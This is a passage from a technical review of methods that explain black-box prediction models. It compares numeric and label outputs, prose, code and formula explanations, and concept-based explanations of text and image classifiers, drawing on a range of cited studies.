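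- A 90-year-old without it has log-odds of −0.6, so each year of age adds 0.06.
- A 70-year-old with it has log-odds of −1.0, so atrial fibrillation adds 0.8.

The constant, −6, follows from any of these answers. In general, a linear function of *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknown numbers, one weight for each input and a constant. *d* + 1 queries are enough to determine them all if the queries vary the inputs independently enough to separate their effects. Three patients who differed only in age would leave the effect of atrial fibrillation unknown.

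Rounding also affects which queries are suitable. If the model returned probabilities as whole percentages, patients aged 70 and 71 would get 14% and 15%, which gives an estimated effect of 0.08 a year. Patients aged 70 and 90 would get 14% and 35%, which gives almost exactly 0.06.

Now suppose the model returns only a flag for patients whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The explainer can find the age at which flags begin by testing the middle of a range, discarding half and repeating. Searching 64 possible ages takes six labels. After two searches, or 12 labels, the explainer would know that flags begin at 86 for patients without atrial fibrillation and at 73 for patients with it.

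Atrial fibrillation therefore counts for about as much as 13 years of age. But more labels could not show how much either adds to the risk, because a model with a different constant and effects twice as strong could flag exactly the same patients. Labels are enough to locate the boundary between the classes, but not to determine how steeply the output changes on either side of it.

The gap widens with more inputs. Determining a linear function of 25 numerical inputs takes 26 suitable queries if the target returns exact numbers. If the target is a classifier with a linear boundary over the same inputs, determining the boundary takes 25 points, or 250 queries at ten labels per point.

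An explainer that sees the numbers and knows the threshold can work out the labels, so the numbers provide at least as much evidence as the labels. Radulovic and colleagues point out that people can adapt methods designed for classifiers to numerical outputs by sorting the outputs into groups, but that doing so loses information.

A language model may not be able to use the extra evidence, however. The *d* + 1 result assumes that the explainer knows the target is linear and does the arithmetic correctly. Real prediction models also contain curves and interactions, which take more queries to find. GPT-4 could freely query the numerical functions in the FIND benchmark, but it reproduced only a third of them.

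On the other hand, an explainer has less to discover when a model outputs labels. For the sepsis model that depends on antibiotics, the explainer needs to find one condition to explain the alerts but dozens of effects to explain the scores, even though each score reveals more than an alert does.

### A classifier's log-odds are numbers

Explaining a classifier can be a regression or a classification task, depending on which output the explainer sees and the tester scores. If a vendor's software returns a probability, the task is regression. The explanation has to give the size of each effect on the log-odds, and R² is a natural score. If the software returns only an alert, the task is classification, even though the model is the same.

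The mean R² of 0.976 in the stroke audit is therefore evidence about explaining models that output numbers. It doesn't show how well Astra would have done if it had seen only whether the models placed each patient above a risk threshold.

The choice of numerical scale matters too. A change in predicted risk from 0.1% to 0.2% is a difference of 0.69 in log-odds, while a change from 50% to 65% is a difference of 0.62. A score based on log-odds therefore penalises the first error slightly more, although a doctor deciding whom to treat would probably care more about the second. A tester can score the same explanation on the probability scale, on the log-odds scale and at the threshold the hospital uses.

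### Predicting without stating the rule

Language models sometimes predict a pattern they fail to describe, whether the outputs are numbers or classes. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, studied this with numerical functions of one input. They showed language models a few points from an unknown function and asked for its value at other inputs. In a separate test, they asked the models to describe the pattern in one sentence and choose one of seven labels, such as "linear increasing", "bell-shaped" and "unclear".

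In some trials, the predicted points lay roughly along a rising line, but the language model chose "unclear". In another, the pattern rose but the model chose "linear decreasing". Other descriptions were correct. Lei and Cooper conclude that naming the shape was often less reliable than predicting the points. They suggest that a model can predict one value by continuing a local pattern, but must combine all the points to name the shape.

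These trials illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is, because Lei and Cooper present only selected examples and give no overall rate. The researchers also asked for quick answers without step-by-step reasoning. A language model that reasons first, or plots the points with code, might name the shape more reliably.

Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, ran a similar test with classes. They created 20 tasks with two numerical inputs, in which the classes formed patterns such as circles, spirals or a checkerboard. For each task, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a table of 160 labelled points and asked it to classify 40 more. In the same answer, it had to explain the rule it had used and write it as a short piece of code. It had no tools, so it could not run code.

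Garnelo and Czarnecki drew the boundary that each stated rule implied and judged whether it resembled the true pattern. In six of the 20 tasks, both the predictions and the rule matched the pattern. In four, the predictions largely matched it but the rule did not. In the other ten, neither matched.

In ten of these 14 failures, Opus's predictions were also wrong, which suggests that it had not found the pattern. In the other four, it seems to have found a pattern that it could use but failed to state.

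Another experiment suggests how Opus could predict without having a rule. For each task, Garnelo and Czarnecki gave it 60 labelled points and had it classify a grid of 400 others. Its answers matched 91% of those from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest known point. Such a classifier can reproduce a spiral pattern without representing it as a spiral. Garnelo and Czarnecki do not claim that Opus works this way internally.

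Opus was describing how it had made its own predictions, not how another model behaved, and the researchers compared its rules with the pattern in the data. The 14 failures therefore don't give a failure rate for explaining black-box classifiers. The task resembles fixed-sample access in one way, because the labels came from a geometric rule that Opus could see only through examples. But the study has no matching tasks with numerical outputs, so it can't show that classes are harder to explain than numbers.

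The results suggest that inferring a classifier from a table gets harder as the number of inputs grows. The researchers varied the number of columns in each table by using random combinations of the original inputs. Opus was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as they added columns. With about 16 or more columns, it was no more accurate on most of the real datasets than always naming the most common class. Opus could still find and copy a column containing the answers in a table with 60 inputs, so reading the table was not the problem.

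Astra described stroke models with 25 inputs much more successfully, but it chose its own queries, saw log-odds and could run code. Any of these differences, or a newer language model, might explain the better result.

### Two tasks without a common scale

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) applies the same method, RashomonLLM, to a classification task and a regression task. RashomonLLM uses a language model in three roles: explaining the outcomes in a dataset, predicting outcomes from the explanation, and using the prediction errors to improve the next explanation. Li tested it with GPT-4o on predicting whether customers would leave a bank and how many months patients would survive after a transplant.

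The results can't show which kind of output is easier to explain. One of Li's measures is how much worse a prediction model becomes without an input that the explanation ranks highly. For the bank, the change was 0.0386 in AUC, the chance that the model ranks a customer who left above one who stayed. For the transplant patients, it was 0.0341 in a normalised measure of numerical error. These figures can't be compared directly because they have different units.

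The datasets also differ in their inputs. The bank data have 10 usable inputs and the transplant data have 57, many of them related, so removing one input means something different in each. Comparing both results with a simpler method does not solve this problem. RashomonLLM scored 69% higher than a single-prompt explainer on the bank data and 22% higher on the transplant data, but the datasets alone could account for the difference between these gains.

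RashomonLLM also explains recorded outcomes rather than the behaviour of an existing black box, so the two scores would not measure faithfulness to a target model even if they had the same units.

An experiment with artificial credit scores is more informative about numerical outputs, because Li knew the formula that produced them. It was a weighted sum of four inputs, such as the number of recent credit inquiries. GPT-4o predicted the scores with different versions of an explanation:

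| Explanation given to GPT-4o | Typical error (root mean square), in points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.97 |
| True formula with 10% noise in the weights | 3.36 |
| True formula with 5% noise | 1.84 |
| True formula with 1% noise | 0.98 |
| True formula | 0.81 |

More precise weights led to better predictions, and the true formula cut the error by 86% compared with no explanation. A test based on labels would have shown much less improvement. The formula's scores have a standard deviation of about 69 points, so even an error of 6 points rarely moves an applicant across a threshold. If a lender approved everyone with an above-average score, label agreement would rise only from about 97% to more than 99%, according to the bell-curve formula.

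### An experiment that could separate the effects

A fair comparison would use the same targets for both kinds of output. Each target would return a number, and the researchers could apply a threshold to turn it into a label. In one session, the explainer would see a set of inputs with the numbers and the threshold. In a separate session, it would see the same inputs with only the labels. A reader would then use each explanation to predict outputs for new inputs.

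Three comparisons would separate the meanings of "easier":

- *Scoring:* The researchers would score the explanation based on numbers twice, once on the reader's numerical predictions and once on the labels they imply. Any difference would come from the scoring, because the explanation and the reader would be the same.
- *Inferring:* They would compare both explanations on labels. If the explainer that saw numbers described the labels better, it must have learned more from the numbers, even if its R² looked unimpressive.
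- *Stating:* They would also ask the explainer to predict the new outputs itself. If it predicted them much better than the reader did, its explanation probably left out something it could use.

R² would be an unfair measure of the explanation based on labels, because labels do not show the scale of the numbers. The researchers could instead test whether the explanation helped the reader rank inputs correctly by output.

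Each target would need several thresholds, including some that make one class rare, and the researchers would report the share of errors removed as well as the raw agreement. They would also need to keep the prompt wording the same, because Lei and Cooper found that a correct hint about the form of a function improved numerical predictions, while a wrong one made them worse. Lei and Cooper also found that asking for many predictions in a single answer produced smoother curves that fitted the known points less well, so a reader should predict one input at a time in every condition.

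A second version of the experiment would let the explainer query the model. The two sessions would then have the same number of queries but different inputs, because the most useful inputs depend on whether the model outputs numbers or labels. The explainer should compare inputs that are far apart when learning a weight from numbers, and choose inputs close to where the class changes when locating a boundary from labels.

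The result would depend heavily on which models are tested. Numbers should be easier to explain than labels when a model is nearly linear, because a few queries reveal a lot about it, but labels should be easier when the scores are complicated and the boundary is simple. Liu and Yang's stroke models would be a practical starting point, since they are already public and Astra's results on their log-odds are known. Researchers could hide the log-odds, return only whether each patient's risk exceeds a threshold, and measure how much worse Astra's descriptions of the high-risk group become.

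## Should the explanation be prose, code or a formula?

An explanation written as code or a formula is easier to test, because a program can run it and compare the results with the target's outputs. Prose is easier to take in, but it often leaves out numbers and exceptions, and two readers may interpret the same sentence differently. However, a person may learn very little from a long program, even if it matches the target exactly.

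### What a sentence leaves out

Imagine a risk score that depends only on age and atrial fibrillation (AF):

```
def score(age, af):
    s = 10
    if age > 70:
        s = s + 2 * (age - 70)
        if af:
            s = s + 15
    if age > 90:
        s = s - 20
    return s
```

A loose sentence about it might be "the score rises with age, especially in patients with AF". A precise one might be "the score is 10 up to age 70 and then rises by 2 points a year; after 70, AF adds 15 points, and patients over 90 score 20 points less". A reader could predict the following from each version:

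| Patient | Loose sentence | Precise sentence | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, with AF | Higher than at 60 without AF (wrong, as both score 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Aged 80, without AF | Higher than at 60 without AF (right) | 30 | 30 |
| Aged 80, with AF | Higher than at 80 without AF (right) | 45 | 45 |
| Aged 92, with AF | Higher than at 90 with AF (wrong, as the scores are 49 and 65) | 49 or 45 | 49 |

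The loose sentence omits the coefficients (2 and 15), the threshold at 70 and the exception for patients over 90. The word "especially" suggests that age and AF interact, but a reader would still expect AF to matter at 60.

The precise sentence includes every number but, unlike the code, is ambiguous about the oldest patients. It could mean that they score 20 points less than the rest of the rule implies, which gives 49 for the 92-year-old, or 20 points less than a 90-year-old, which gives 45.

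Prose can be short and exact when the language has a word for what the function computes. "The output is 1 if the number is prime" defines a function completely and is shorter than any program that computes it. Risk models trained on hospital records rarely match a concept that has a name, so an exact description of one has to list the model's parameters.

### Putting a known formula into words

In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler tested how well prose conveys a formula. Their explainer was given the formula, so any failure had to come from writing or reading the text.

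The researchers first used symbolic regression to fit formulas to five datasets. Llama 3 8B, a small language model from 2024, then described each formula in prose. A separate copy of Llama acted as the reader and tried to write down the original formula from the description alone. A program compared the two formulas on 200 inputs and recorded the largest difference, which the researchers call the *faithfulness gap*:

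δ = largest value of |*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)|

Here *f* is the original formula and *g* is the one the reader recovered. If the gap was more than 2% of the standard deviation of the outputs, the explainer was prompted to write a new, more detailed description. The reader had up to two attempts at each of five levels of detail.

This test is much stricter than the R² scores in earlier sections, because one bad prediction is enough to fail it. If the errors never exceeded 2% of the standard deviation of the target's outputs, R² would be at least 0.9996.

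| What the prompt asked for | Runs that first passed at this level |
|---|---|
| The overall trend | 10 |
| Each term and the direction of its effect | 133 |
| The relative size of the effects | 33 |
| Curves and interactions | 23 |
| A full mathematical account of every term | 11 |
| Never passed | 40 |

The formulas matched in 210 of the 250 runs (84%), and most of these runs needed only the second level of detail. This is surprising, because the direction of each effect is not enough to recover its coefficient. However, the levels describe only what the prompt requested, and the explainer, which was given the formula, probably included numbers beyond that. On a second attempt, the reader also received its earlier formula and a indication of the error's size, which may have helped some runs pass.

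Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the link was weak. The correlation between the level of detail and the number of symbols in the formula was 0.28, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation. One reason may be that all the formulas were short, with 3 to 17 symbols. Another is that the correlation presumably excludes the hardest cases, because runs that never passed have no final level of detail.

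The level of detail also depended heavily on chance. In four of the five datasets, it varied more between repeated runs on the same formula than between different formulas. Mayrhuber and colleagues attribute this variation to the reader's step, although the explainer's text also changed from run to run.

The pass rate was lowest, at 62%, for an artificial dataset with curves and interactions. It was 100% for another dataset where the formula was always *x*₁ × *x*₂, which has no coefficients to lose. A newer language model would probably fail less often, but 40 failures on such short formulas show that wording alone can make an explanation unfaithful.

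### A model made of sentences

*Verbalized Machine Learning* (Xiao, Bamler and colleagues, 2024) used prose as the prediction model itself. Most models store what they have learned as numbers, called parameters, but here the parameters are sentences. One language model, the learner, reads the sentences and predicts the output for each new input. Another, the optimizer, looks at ten examples with the learner's predictions and the correct outputs, and rewrites the sentences to reduce the errors. The two steps repeat with new examples.

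In one test, the data came from the formula 3*x*² + *x* + 2 with random noise added. At first, the sentences stated only that the task was to predict one number from another. The optimizer, Llama 3 70B, first described a straight line. After receiving the errors, it switched to a quadratic curve and then adjusted the coefficients. The average squared error was 2.38, compared with 62.96 when Llama predicted directly from the examples. But in another run, the optimizer never switched from the straight line.

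A language model can make wrong predictions from a correct explanation. Xiao and colleagues point out that a language model can understand a formula and still miscalculate its output. They saw a similar problem when Llama 3.1 8B learned instructions for a mathematical word problem. The instructions were correct after one round of rewriting, but Llama answered only about 91% of new versions of the problem correctly. Later rounds added instructions to check the calculations, and accuracy rose to 98%. When a language model reads a prose explanation, a tester therefore has to work out whether a wrong prediction comes from the explanation or from the reader's arithmetic. Using a program to evaluate a formula avoids this problem.

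The sentences could also become needlessly complicated. In a task that involved separating two groups of points, the optimizer immediately found that checking whether *x* was above or below zero separated them perfectly. It kept revising this rule, and by step 80 the description had become a very deep decision tree. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions but not short descriptions.

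Xiao and colleagues used the method to learn from data, not to explain an existing model. To explain a model with it, one could replace the correct outputs with that model's outputs, including its mistakes.

### Searching for a program

A language model can also write several candidate programs and let a computer choose between them. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, tested this approach. "ERM" stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the candidate that makes the fewest errors on known examples. Their method has three steps:

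1. The language model sees 100 labelled examples and writes up to five Python programs that might have produced the labels.
2. A computer runs each program on another 100 examples that the language model has not seen.
3. The program with the fewest errors on those examples becomes the answer.

Using new examples in the second step helps avoid the problem with MaNtLE, which chose rules by how well they fitted the ten examples it had already been given.

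A language model writes mostly plausible programs. Trying random ones would be hopeless, because even an alphabet of ten symbols allows 10²⁰ programs of 20 symbols. If each program the model writes has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of five independent attempts will be right 41% of the time. If the chance is 50%, this rises to 97%.

Singhal and colleagues tested the method on 13 hidden rules that assign one of two labels to a long input, such as a string of 100 zeros and ones. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5 on six of them, where guessing would score about 50%:

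| Hidden rule | Labels new inputs directly, with tools | Writes programs, without tools | Writes programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Is the number of 1s in ten secret positions odd or even? | 79% | 50% | 100% |
| Does the string contain 10101010? | 51% | 65% | 100% |
| Is the number prime? | 62% | 53% | 100% |
| Is the number prime after adding 47? | 56% | 64% | 81% |
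| A label computed from a cryptographic hash | 46% | 50% | 50% |

When GPT-5 had tools, the programs it wrote scored 100% on 10 of the 13 rules. It did much worse on most of them when it had to label the inputs itself. This is the opposite of what Garnelo and Czarnecki sometimes saw with Opus, which predicted patterns correctly but described them wrongly. So asking for a program can reveal a rule that a language model's own predictions would not show. But without tools, the only rule GPT-5 found exactly was the first one in the table.

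An explanation written as code can still be hard to infer from examples. For instance, a few lines of code can compute a label based on a cryptographic hash, but a tiny change to the input can alter the whole hash, so the examples give no usable evidence of which lines those are.

Short programs generated the labels for these tasks, so an exact answer always existed. A neural network trained on patient records may have no short program that matches it. Singhal and colleagues also tried five real datasets, where their programs were about as accurate as standard prediction methods. But they measured accuracy against the recorded labels and did not try to imitate a trained model.

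*Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, by Tey and Jiang, comes closer to explaining a black box. This Stanford course project has only preliminary results. The students used reinforcement learning, rewarding a language model for writing programs whose outputs matched the target's. They describe the reward as the match on held-out cases in one place and on cases from the prompt in another, but they report testing the final programs on 100 held-out cases.

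The targets were 11 small programs, such as one that classifies triangles. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model wrote programs from fixed examples, and training raised their average match from 64% to 91%. An 8-billion-parameter model had to choose its own queries, and training raised its average from 28% to 61%. The language models and training differed, so comparing 91% with 61% is not a fair test of examples against queries.

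The hardest target converted marks into letter grades. The trained models usually found the right structure but put the thresholds in the wrong places, for example by starting an A at 90 instead of 93. Many schools start an A at 90, so this error may come from the models' prior knowledge.

Tey and Jiang also explained some of the behaviour of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google. They asked it whether to buy various houses, described by cost, size and distance to a school. A four-line program matched 87% of its answers on new houses. The program recommended a house if it cost less than 150,000, was larger than 1,000 square feet and was more than 0.2 from a school. This rule is easy to read, but they don't report how often Gemini answered "no", so we can't compare the 87% with the score a program would get by always answering "no".

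### Can people use what they read?

A program can evaluate a formula of any length, even one too long for a person to work through. Astra's formulas typically had over 100 terms, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not take one in at a glance.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) measured how well people apply much shorter explanations. These explanations described neural networks that used six attributes to sort wines or mushrooms into two types. Some of the 340 participants received a small decision tree, which resembles code because it consists of if-then tests. Others received weights for a formula that multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results, and a third group received a mixture of the two. Participants then predicted the network's answers for new items, with the explanation visible for only some of them.

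Both kinds of explanation matched the network on 90% of the items, so a program following either one exactly would have scored 90%. People scored much lower, and the better format depended on the dataset. With the explanation visible, they correctly predicted 79% of the network's answers on the mushroom data from the tree and 66% from the weights. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree worked better there because the mushroom data were less linear and the tree itself was slightly smaller.

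For wine, people scored 75% with the tree in view and 64% without it, while people who had learned the weights scored 72% from memory. The weights also helped more when people had to change one attribute of a wine to make the network give the other answer. People succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with a tree.

These figures may be optimistic because the researchers excluded 300 other people who failed a comprehension check. Making the explanations longer had no significant effect, but even the longest had only six weights or three levels of tests. The study therefore does not show how people would cope with a hundred terms.

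One obstacle to using a formula is the mental arithmetic it requires. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether imaginary aliens were healthy, using a weight for each physical trait. The weights explained single predictions, but applying them required the same arithmetic as a short formula. Results on this task varied widely between people, which the researchers attribute to the arithmetic.

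When explanations are short, making them longer mostly slows readers down. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) found that longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports that greater length added about 10 seconds to response times, while introducing new concepts added about 20. Shortening an explanation by inventing a term such as "severe stroke pattern" may therefore make it slower to use.

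A faithful explanation does not guarantee understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations of an AI system's decisions and asked them to name the feature that drove those decisions. Only 14 of the 51 people given fully correct explanations could do so, compared with 2 of the 48 given explanations that were 55% correct.

People may also trust code without learning much from it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's statements about a dataset. They rated the chatbot as more reliable when they saw the code behind a statement, but their understanding of the system did not improve significantly. Citations improved both. The code explained individual statements rather than a whole model, so this is only indirect evidence about programs as global explanations.

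Prose has a similar weakness. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) reports a study of 30 people, who preferred explanations in ordinary language to decision trees and used them faster. But they made more mistakes in a row with the language explanations than with the trees.

None of these studies compared prose, code and a formula for the same black box. Until one does, an auditor could ask the explainer for both a program and a short prose summary, and test each separately on the same new inputs. If the program matches the target much better than a reader of the summary does, the summary probably omits something important or expresses it badly. The auditor can then look at the inputs where the program's predictions differ from the reader's. For the imaginary risk score, many of those inputs would be patients over 90, and adding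 one sentence about them would remove the summary's most misleading error.

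## What changes when the inputs are text or images?

A table's columns name its inputs, such as "age" and "blood pressure". Sentences and photographs have no such columns, so the explainer first has to find the *concepts* that the target model responds to, such as a mention of sport or a pair of glasses. It then has to vary one concept while leaving everything else unchanged. Current methods often find the main concept behind an output, but they rarely give a reader enough information to predict the target's outputs on new inputs.

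### Why concepts are harder than columns

A small colour photograph, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers. An explainer could change any one of them and query the target, but the result would rarely mean anything to a person. A meaningful change, such as adding glasses to a face, alters thousands of numbers at once. It may also alter the shadows or the eyebrows, and either could have changed the target's output. Text has the same problem, because making a complaint more polite usually also makes it longer and replaces many of its words.

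The reader's job also gets harder. To apply the rule "the model returns 'old' for people with glasses", a reader must first judge whether a photograph shows glasses. In the notation used earlier, the reader's prediction becomes

*g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*(*x*))

where *c*(*x*) lists the concepts the reader sees in the input *x*, and *h* is the rule that turns them into an output. For a table, *c*(*x*) is just the row itself. For an image, even a correct rule gives wrong predictions if the reader misjudges which concepts are present. If the target responds to something that has no name, nobody can write the rule in the first place.

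### Summarising the phrases that excite a function

For text, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, introduced a method called SASC (Summarize and Score). It works on any function that turns text into a number, such as the probability that a language model gives to a particular next word. SASC needs only the function's outputs and a collection of texts to start from:

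1. It runs the function on the three-word phrases in the collection and finds the 50 with the highest outputs.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, reads a random 30 of these and writes five candidate summaries, such as "sports".
3. For each candidate, GPT-3 writes 20 new sentences, half of them about the topic and half not.
4. SASC runs the function on the new sentences and returns the candidate with the highest score.

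The score is

score = [average *f*(related sentences) − average *f*(unrelated sentences)] / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the function's outputs on the original collection. If related sentences average 7, unrelated ones average 4 and σ is 1.5, the score is 2. A summary that GPT-3 invented should score close to zero, because sentences about it would not raise the output.

Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial functions. Each one measured how close a text was in meaning to a hidden phrase, such as "related to math". The researchers judged whether each explanation was essentially the same as the hidden phrase:

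| Condition | SASC | GPT-3's summary without scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases from relevant texts | 88% | 75% |
| Phrases from another collection, picked at random | 67% | 54% |
| Large random errors in the outputs used for summarising | 68% | 46% |

Testing the candidates on new sentences helped most when the outputs were noisy. The second row shows how much SASC depends on its starting texts, since a collection without mathematics is unlikely to lead to the explanation "related to math". The language models in the FIND benchmark had a similar problem when they chose their own words to query and never came across the hidden concept.

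Short phrases also limit what SASC can find. It gave "language" as the explanation for a function that responded to ungrammatical text, perhaps because three words are often too few to show that a sentence is ungrammatical. Some other wrong explanations were closer to the correct one, such as "negative language and criticism" for "derogatory".

Singh and colleagues also ran SASC on functions taken from inside BERT, an older language model, and compared its explanations with ones that people had written. SASC's explanation scored higher 61% of the time, and its average score was 1.6, compared with 1.0 for the human explanations. But the comparison favours SASC, because SASC selects its explanations by this score and the people were not trying to maximise it.

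### What raises the output is only part of the function

A high score does not mean that a reader could predict the function's outputs. Suppose a function returns 10 for texts about sport (10% of the collection), 6 for texts about food (20%) and 0 for everything else. The explanation "sports" would score about 2.5, well above the average score in BERT, if the unrelated sentences had the same mix of topics as the non-sport texts. But a reader who could only tell whether a text was about sport would reach an R² of at most 0.55, and would need the average outputs for sport and non-sport texts to do so. The explanation gives neither average and leaves out food.

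Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit. SASC describes the inputs that produce the largest outputs, and it assumes that a short phrase can describe them. Running it on the negative of the function would describe the inputs that produce the lowest outputs, but not those in the middle of the range. For a classifier, one could run SASC on each class's probability to learn what a typical member of each class looks like. But one would learn little about texts near the boundary between classes, where a reader most needs help.

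Therapy, a method Antoine Chaffin and Julien Delaunay published in 2023, needs no existing texts to start from. A language model writes new texts, using the target classifier's scores to steer them towards a chosen class. A simple linear model then learns which words in these texts predict the classifier's labels. This suits an auditor who cannot see the confidential documents a classifier normally handles. The result is a list of words with weights, so a person still has to work out what the words have in common.

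### From altered images to tested rules

For images, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, start from *counterfactual images*. A counterfactual image differs from an original just enough to change the target's answer. If turning a red metal block into a red rubber one changes the answer from 1 to 0, the material probably matters. One pair leaves many explanations open, so GIFT collects many pairs and looks for a pattern:

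| Stage | What happens | What it needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An image generator makes counterfactual images | The weights, in the methods GIFT used |
| 2 | A model that handles both images and text describes the change in each pair | Nothing more |
| 3 | A language model reads the descriptions and proposes general rules | The target's answers for both images |
| 4 | Other programs test each rule on new images and edited copies | The target's answers |
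| 5 | A person or program combines promising rules and tests them again | The target's answers |

GIFT is therefore not a black-box method as it stands. Zablocki and colleagues require a *differentiable* target, meaning that a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. That calculation normally uses the target's weights. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) offers a possible alternative. It runs the target on altered images, trains a second network on the results, and uses that network to find changes that flip the target's answer. Replacing GIFT's first stage with this method could let the whole process work from queries, although the quality of the rules might change.

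The fourth stage begins with a cheap filter. A program that answers questions about images checks whether each one contains the concept, and GIFT measures how strongly the concept goes with the target's label. An image editor then adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The *causal concept effect* is the average change in the target's answer:

effect = | average of *M*(image with concept) − *M*(image without concept) |

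*M* is 1 if the target returns the class in question and 0 otherwise, so an effect of 100% means the concept alone determines the answer. The effect is the absolute value of the average change, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. If adding a hat turned 30% of faces from "young" to "old" and another 30% from "old" to "young", the effect of hats would be zero.

### Coloured blocks, faces and traffic

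Zablocki and colleagues first used images from CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple coloured objects. They trained two kinds of neural network to detect each of six things, such as a cyan object or a yellow rubber object. GIFT received no hint of what the classes meant. In 11 of the 12 cases, the correct rule had the largest effect among the two to six candidates:

| What the classifier detects | Effect of the correct rule, ResNet-34 | Effect of the correct rule, ViT |
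|---|---|---|
| Purple object | 71% | 70% |
| Yellow rubber object | 67% | 72% |
| Cyan object | 62% | 63% |
| Red metal object | 62%, found only in stage 5 | 71% |
| Rubber object | 30% | 31% |
| Metal object | 24% | 37% |

If the classifiers and the edits were perfect, every figure in the table would be 100%, because adding or removing the object would always change the right answer. The shortfall shows how much error the classifiers, the image editor and the question-answering program introduce. Because of this error, the effects can be used to rank rules about one classifier but not to compare classifiers. For example, the correct rule "metal object" scored 24% for one network, while the incomplete rule "red object" scored 43% for the network that detected red metal objects.

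The language model failed only on that network. It proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, and the researchers had to combine them to get the correct rule. When the language model received a separate caption for each image instead of the descriptions of changes, it found only four of the 12 rules.

Results were less clear-cut for real photographs. One target classified faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, as "old" or "young". Among single concepts, a receding hairline had the strongest statistical link with the answer "old", but editing it had an effect of only 6.5%. Glasses had a weaker link but a larger effect, 10.5%. Zablocki and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to associate glasses with age from its training data, where older people wore them more often. Combining glasses with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes raised the effect to 26.8%.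 Editing all three concepts still left most of the classifier's answers unchanged, so they are far from a complete rule.

The classifier in the last test had a planted flaw, like Liu and Yang's stroke models. Other researchers had trained it to decide from photographs of traffic whether a car can turn right, and had deliberately labelled every training image with a vehicle on the left as "cannot turn right". GIFT ranked "dense traffic" first, with an effect of 51%, and "dense traffic in the left lane" second, with 45%. The top result may partly reflect the planted bias, because adding dense traffic probably puts vehicles in the left lane too. A person would still have to notice that the second rule makes no sense for a right turn. In an earlier study, 35% of people who looked through counterfactual images missed this bias.

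These results come from the 2024 version of the paper. Zablocki and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 and described GIFT in its title as a framework "towards" such explanations.

### Searching with probabilities alone

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) works under stricter conditions. It receives only the target's probability for a class, with no weights, training images or class name. It looks for words that describe images the target would put in that class.

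The search begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object". An image generator draws the picture, and the target returns its probability for the class. UNBOX then compares this probability, *s*, with a running average of earlier ones:

trend = *s* − running average

A program turns the result into a short written instruction. For example, if the probability has risen but is still below 0.001, the instruction is to try a very different subject or setting. One language model suggests how to change the prompt, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The cycle repeats until the target has chosen the class for ten images in a row, up to a limit of 1,000 times.

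When a prompt does well, UNBOX also generates an image for each of its main words and keeps the five words whose images get the highest probabilities. The list helps because a class can have several typical features, and improving a prompt step by step might capture only one. For example, huskies, snow, a sled and people in winter clothes may all raise the probability of "dog sled". In a test on ten classes, removing both the record of successful prompts and the instructions on how much to change lowered the similarity between UNBOX's words and the class names from 0.90 to 0.50.

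The main test covered 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two kinds of network. Carnemolla and colleagues used a language model to measure how close each list of five words was in meaning to the class's name. They compared UNBOX with CLIPDissect and WWW, which describe individual units inside a network, and with *DEXTER*, an earlier method from their own group (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025).

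| Method | Access beyond the target's outputs | Similarity, ResNet50 | Similarity, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| UNBOX | None | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did well for a method with so little access, but its score measures how similar its words are to the class name, which doesn't show that they describe the target's behaviour faithfully. If the target recognises snorkels by the water around them, "water" describes its behaviour better than "snorkel" but would score lower. Carnemolla and colleagues make this point. They did not test whether anyone could use the words to predict the target's answers for new images.

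Some of the words pointed to features that should not decide the class. Water, waves and sea animals raised the probability of "snorkel" in one network, and general scenes of typing raised "space bar" in the other. These are selected examples, and the researchers also examined them with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network. Grad-CAM uses the network's internals, so an auditor with only probabilities could not use it.

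UNBOX also has no stage like GIFT's edits, which try to change one concept at a time. If the generator draws a beach whenever the prompt contains "wave", the images also contain sand and sky. Removing only the waves would test more directly whether the target responds to them or to the rest of the beach.

### Finding a known bias in bird photographs

Carnemolla and colleagues searched for such features more systematically in Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds where they don't always belong. Most waterbirds in the training images appear over water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. UNBOX started from "a picture of a bird". Whenever the target was confident about a generated image, another model listed details it detected in that image. The most common details included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds.

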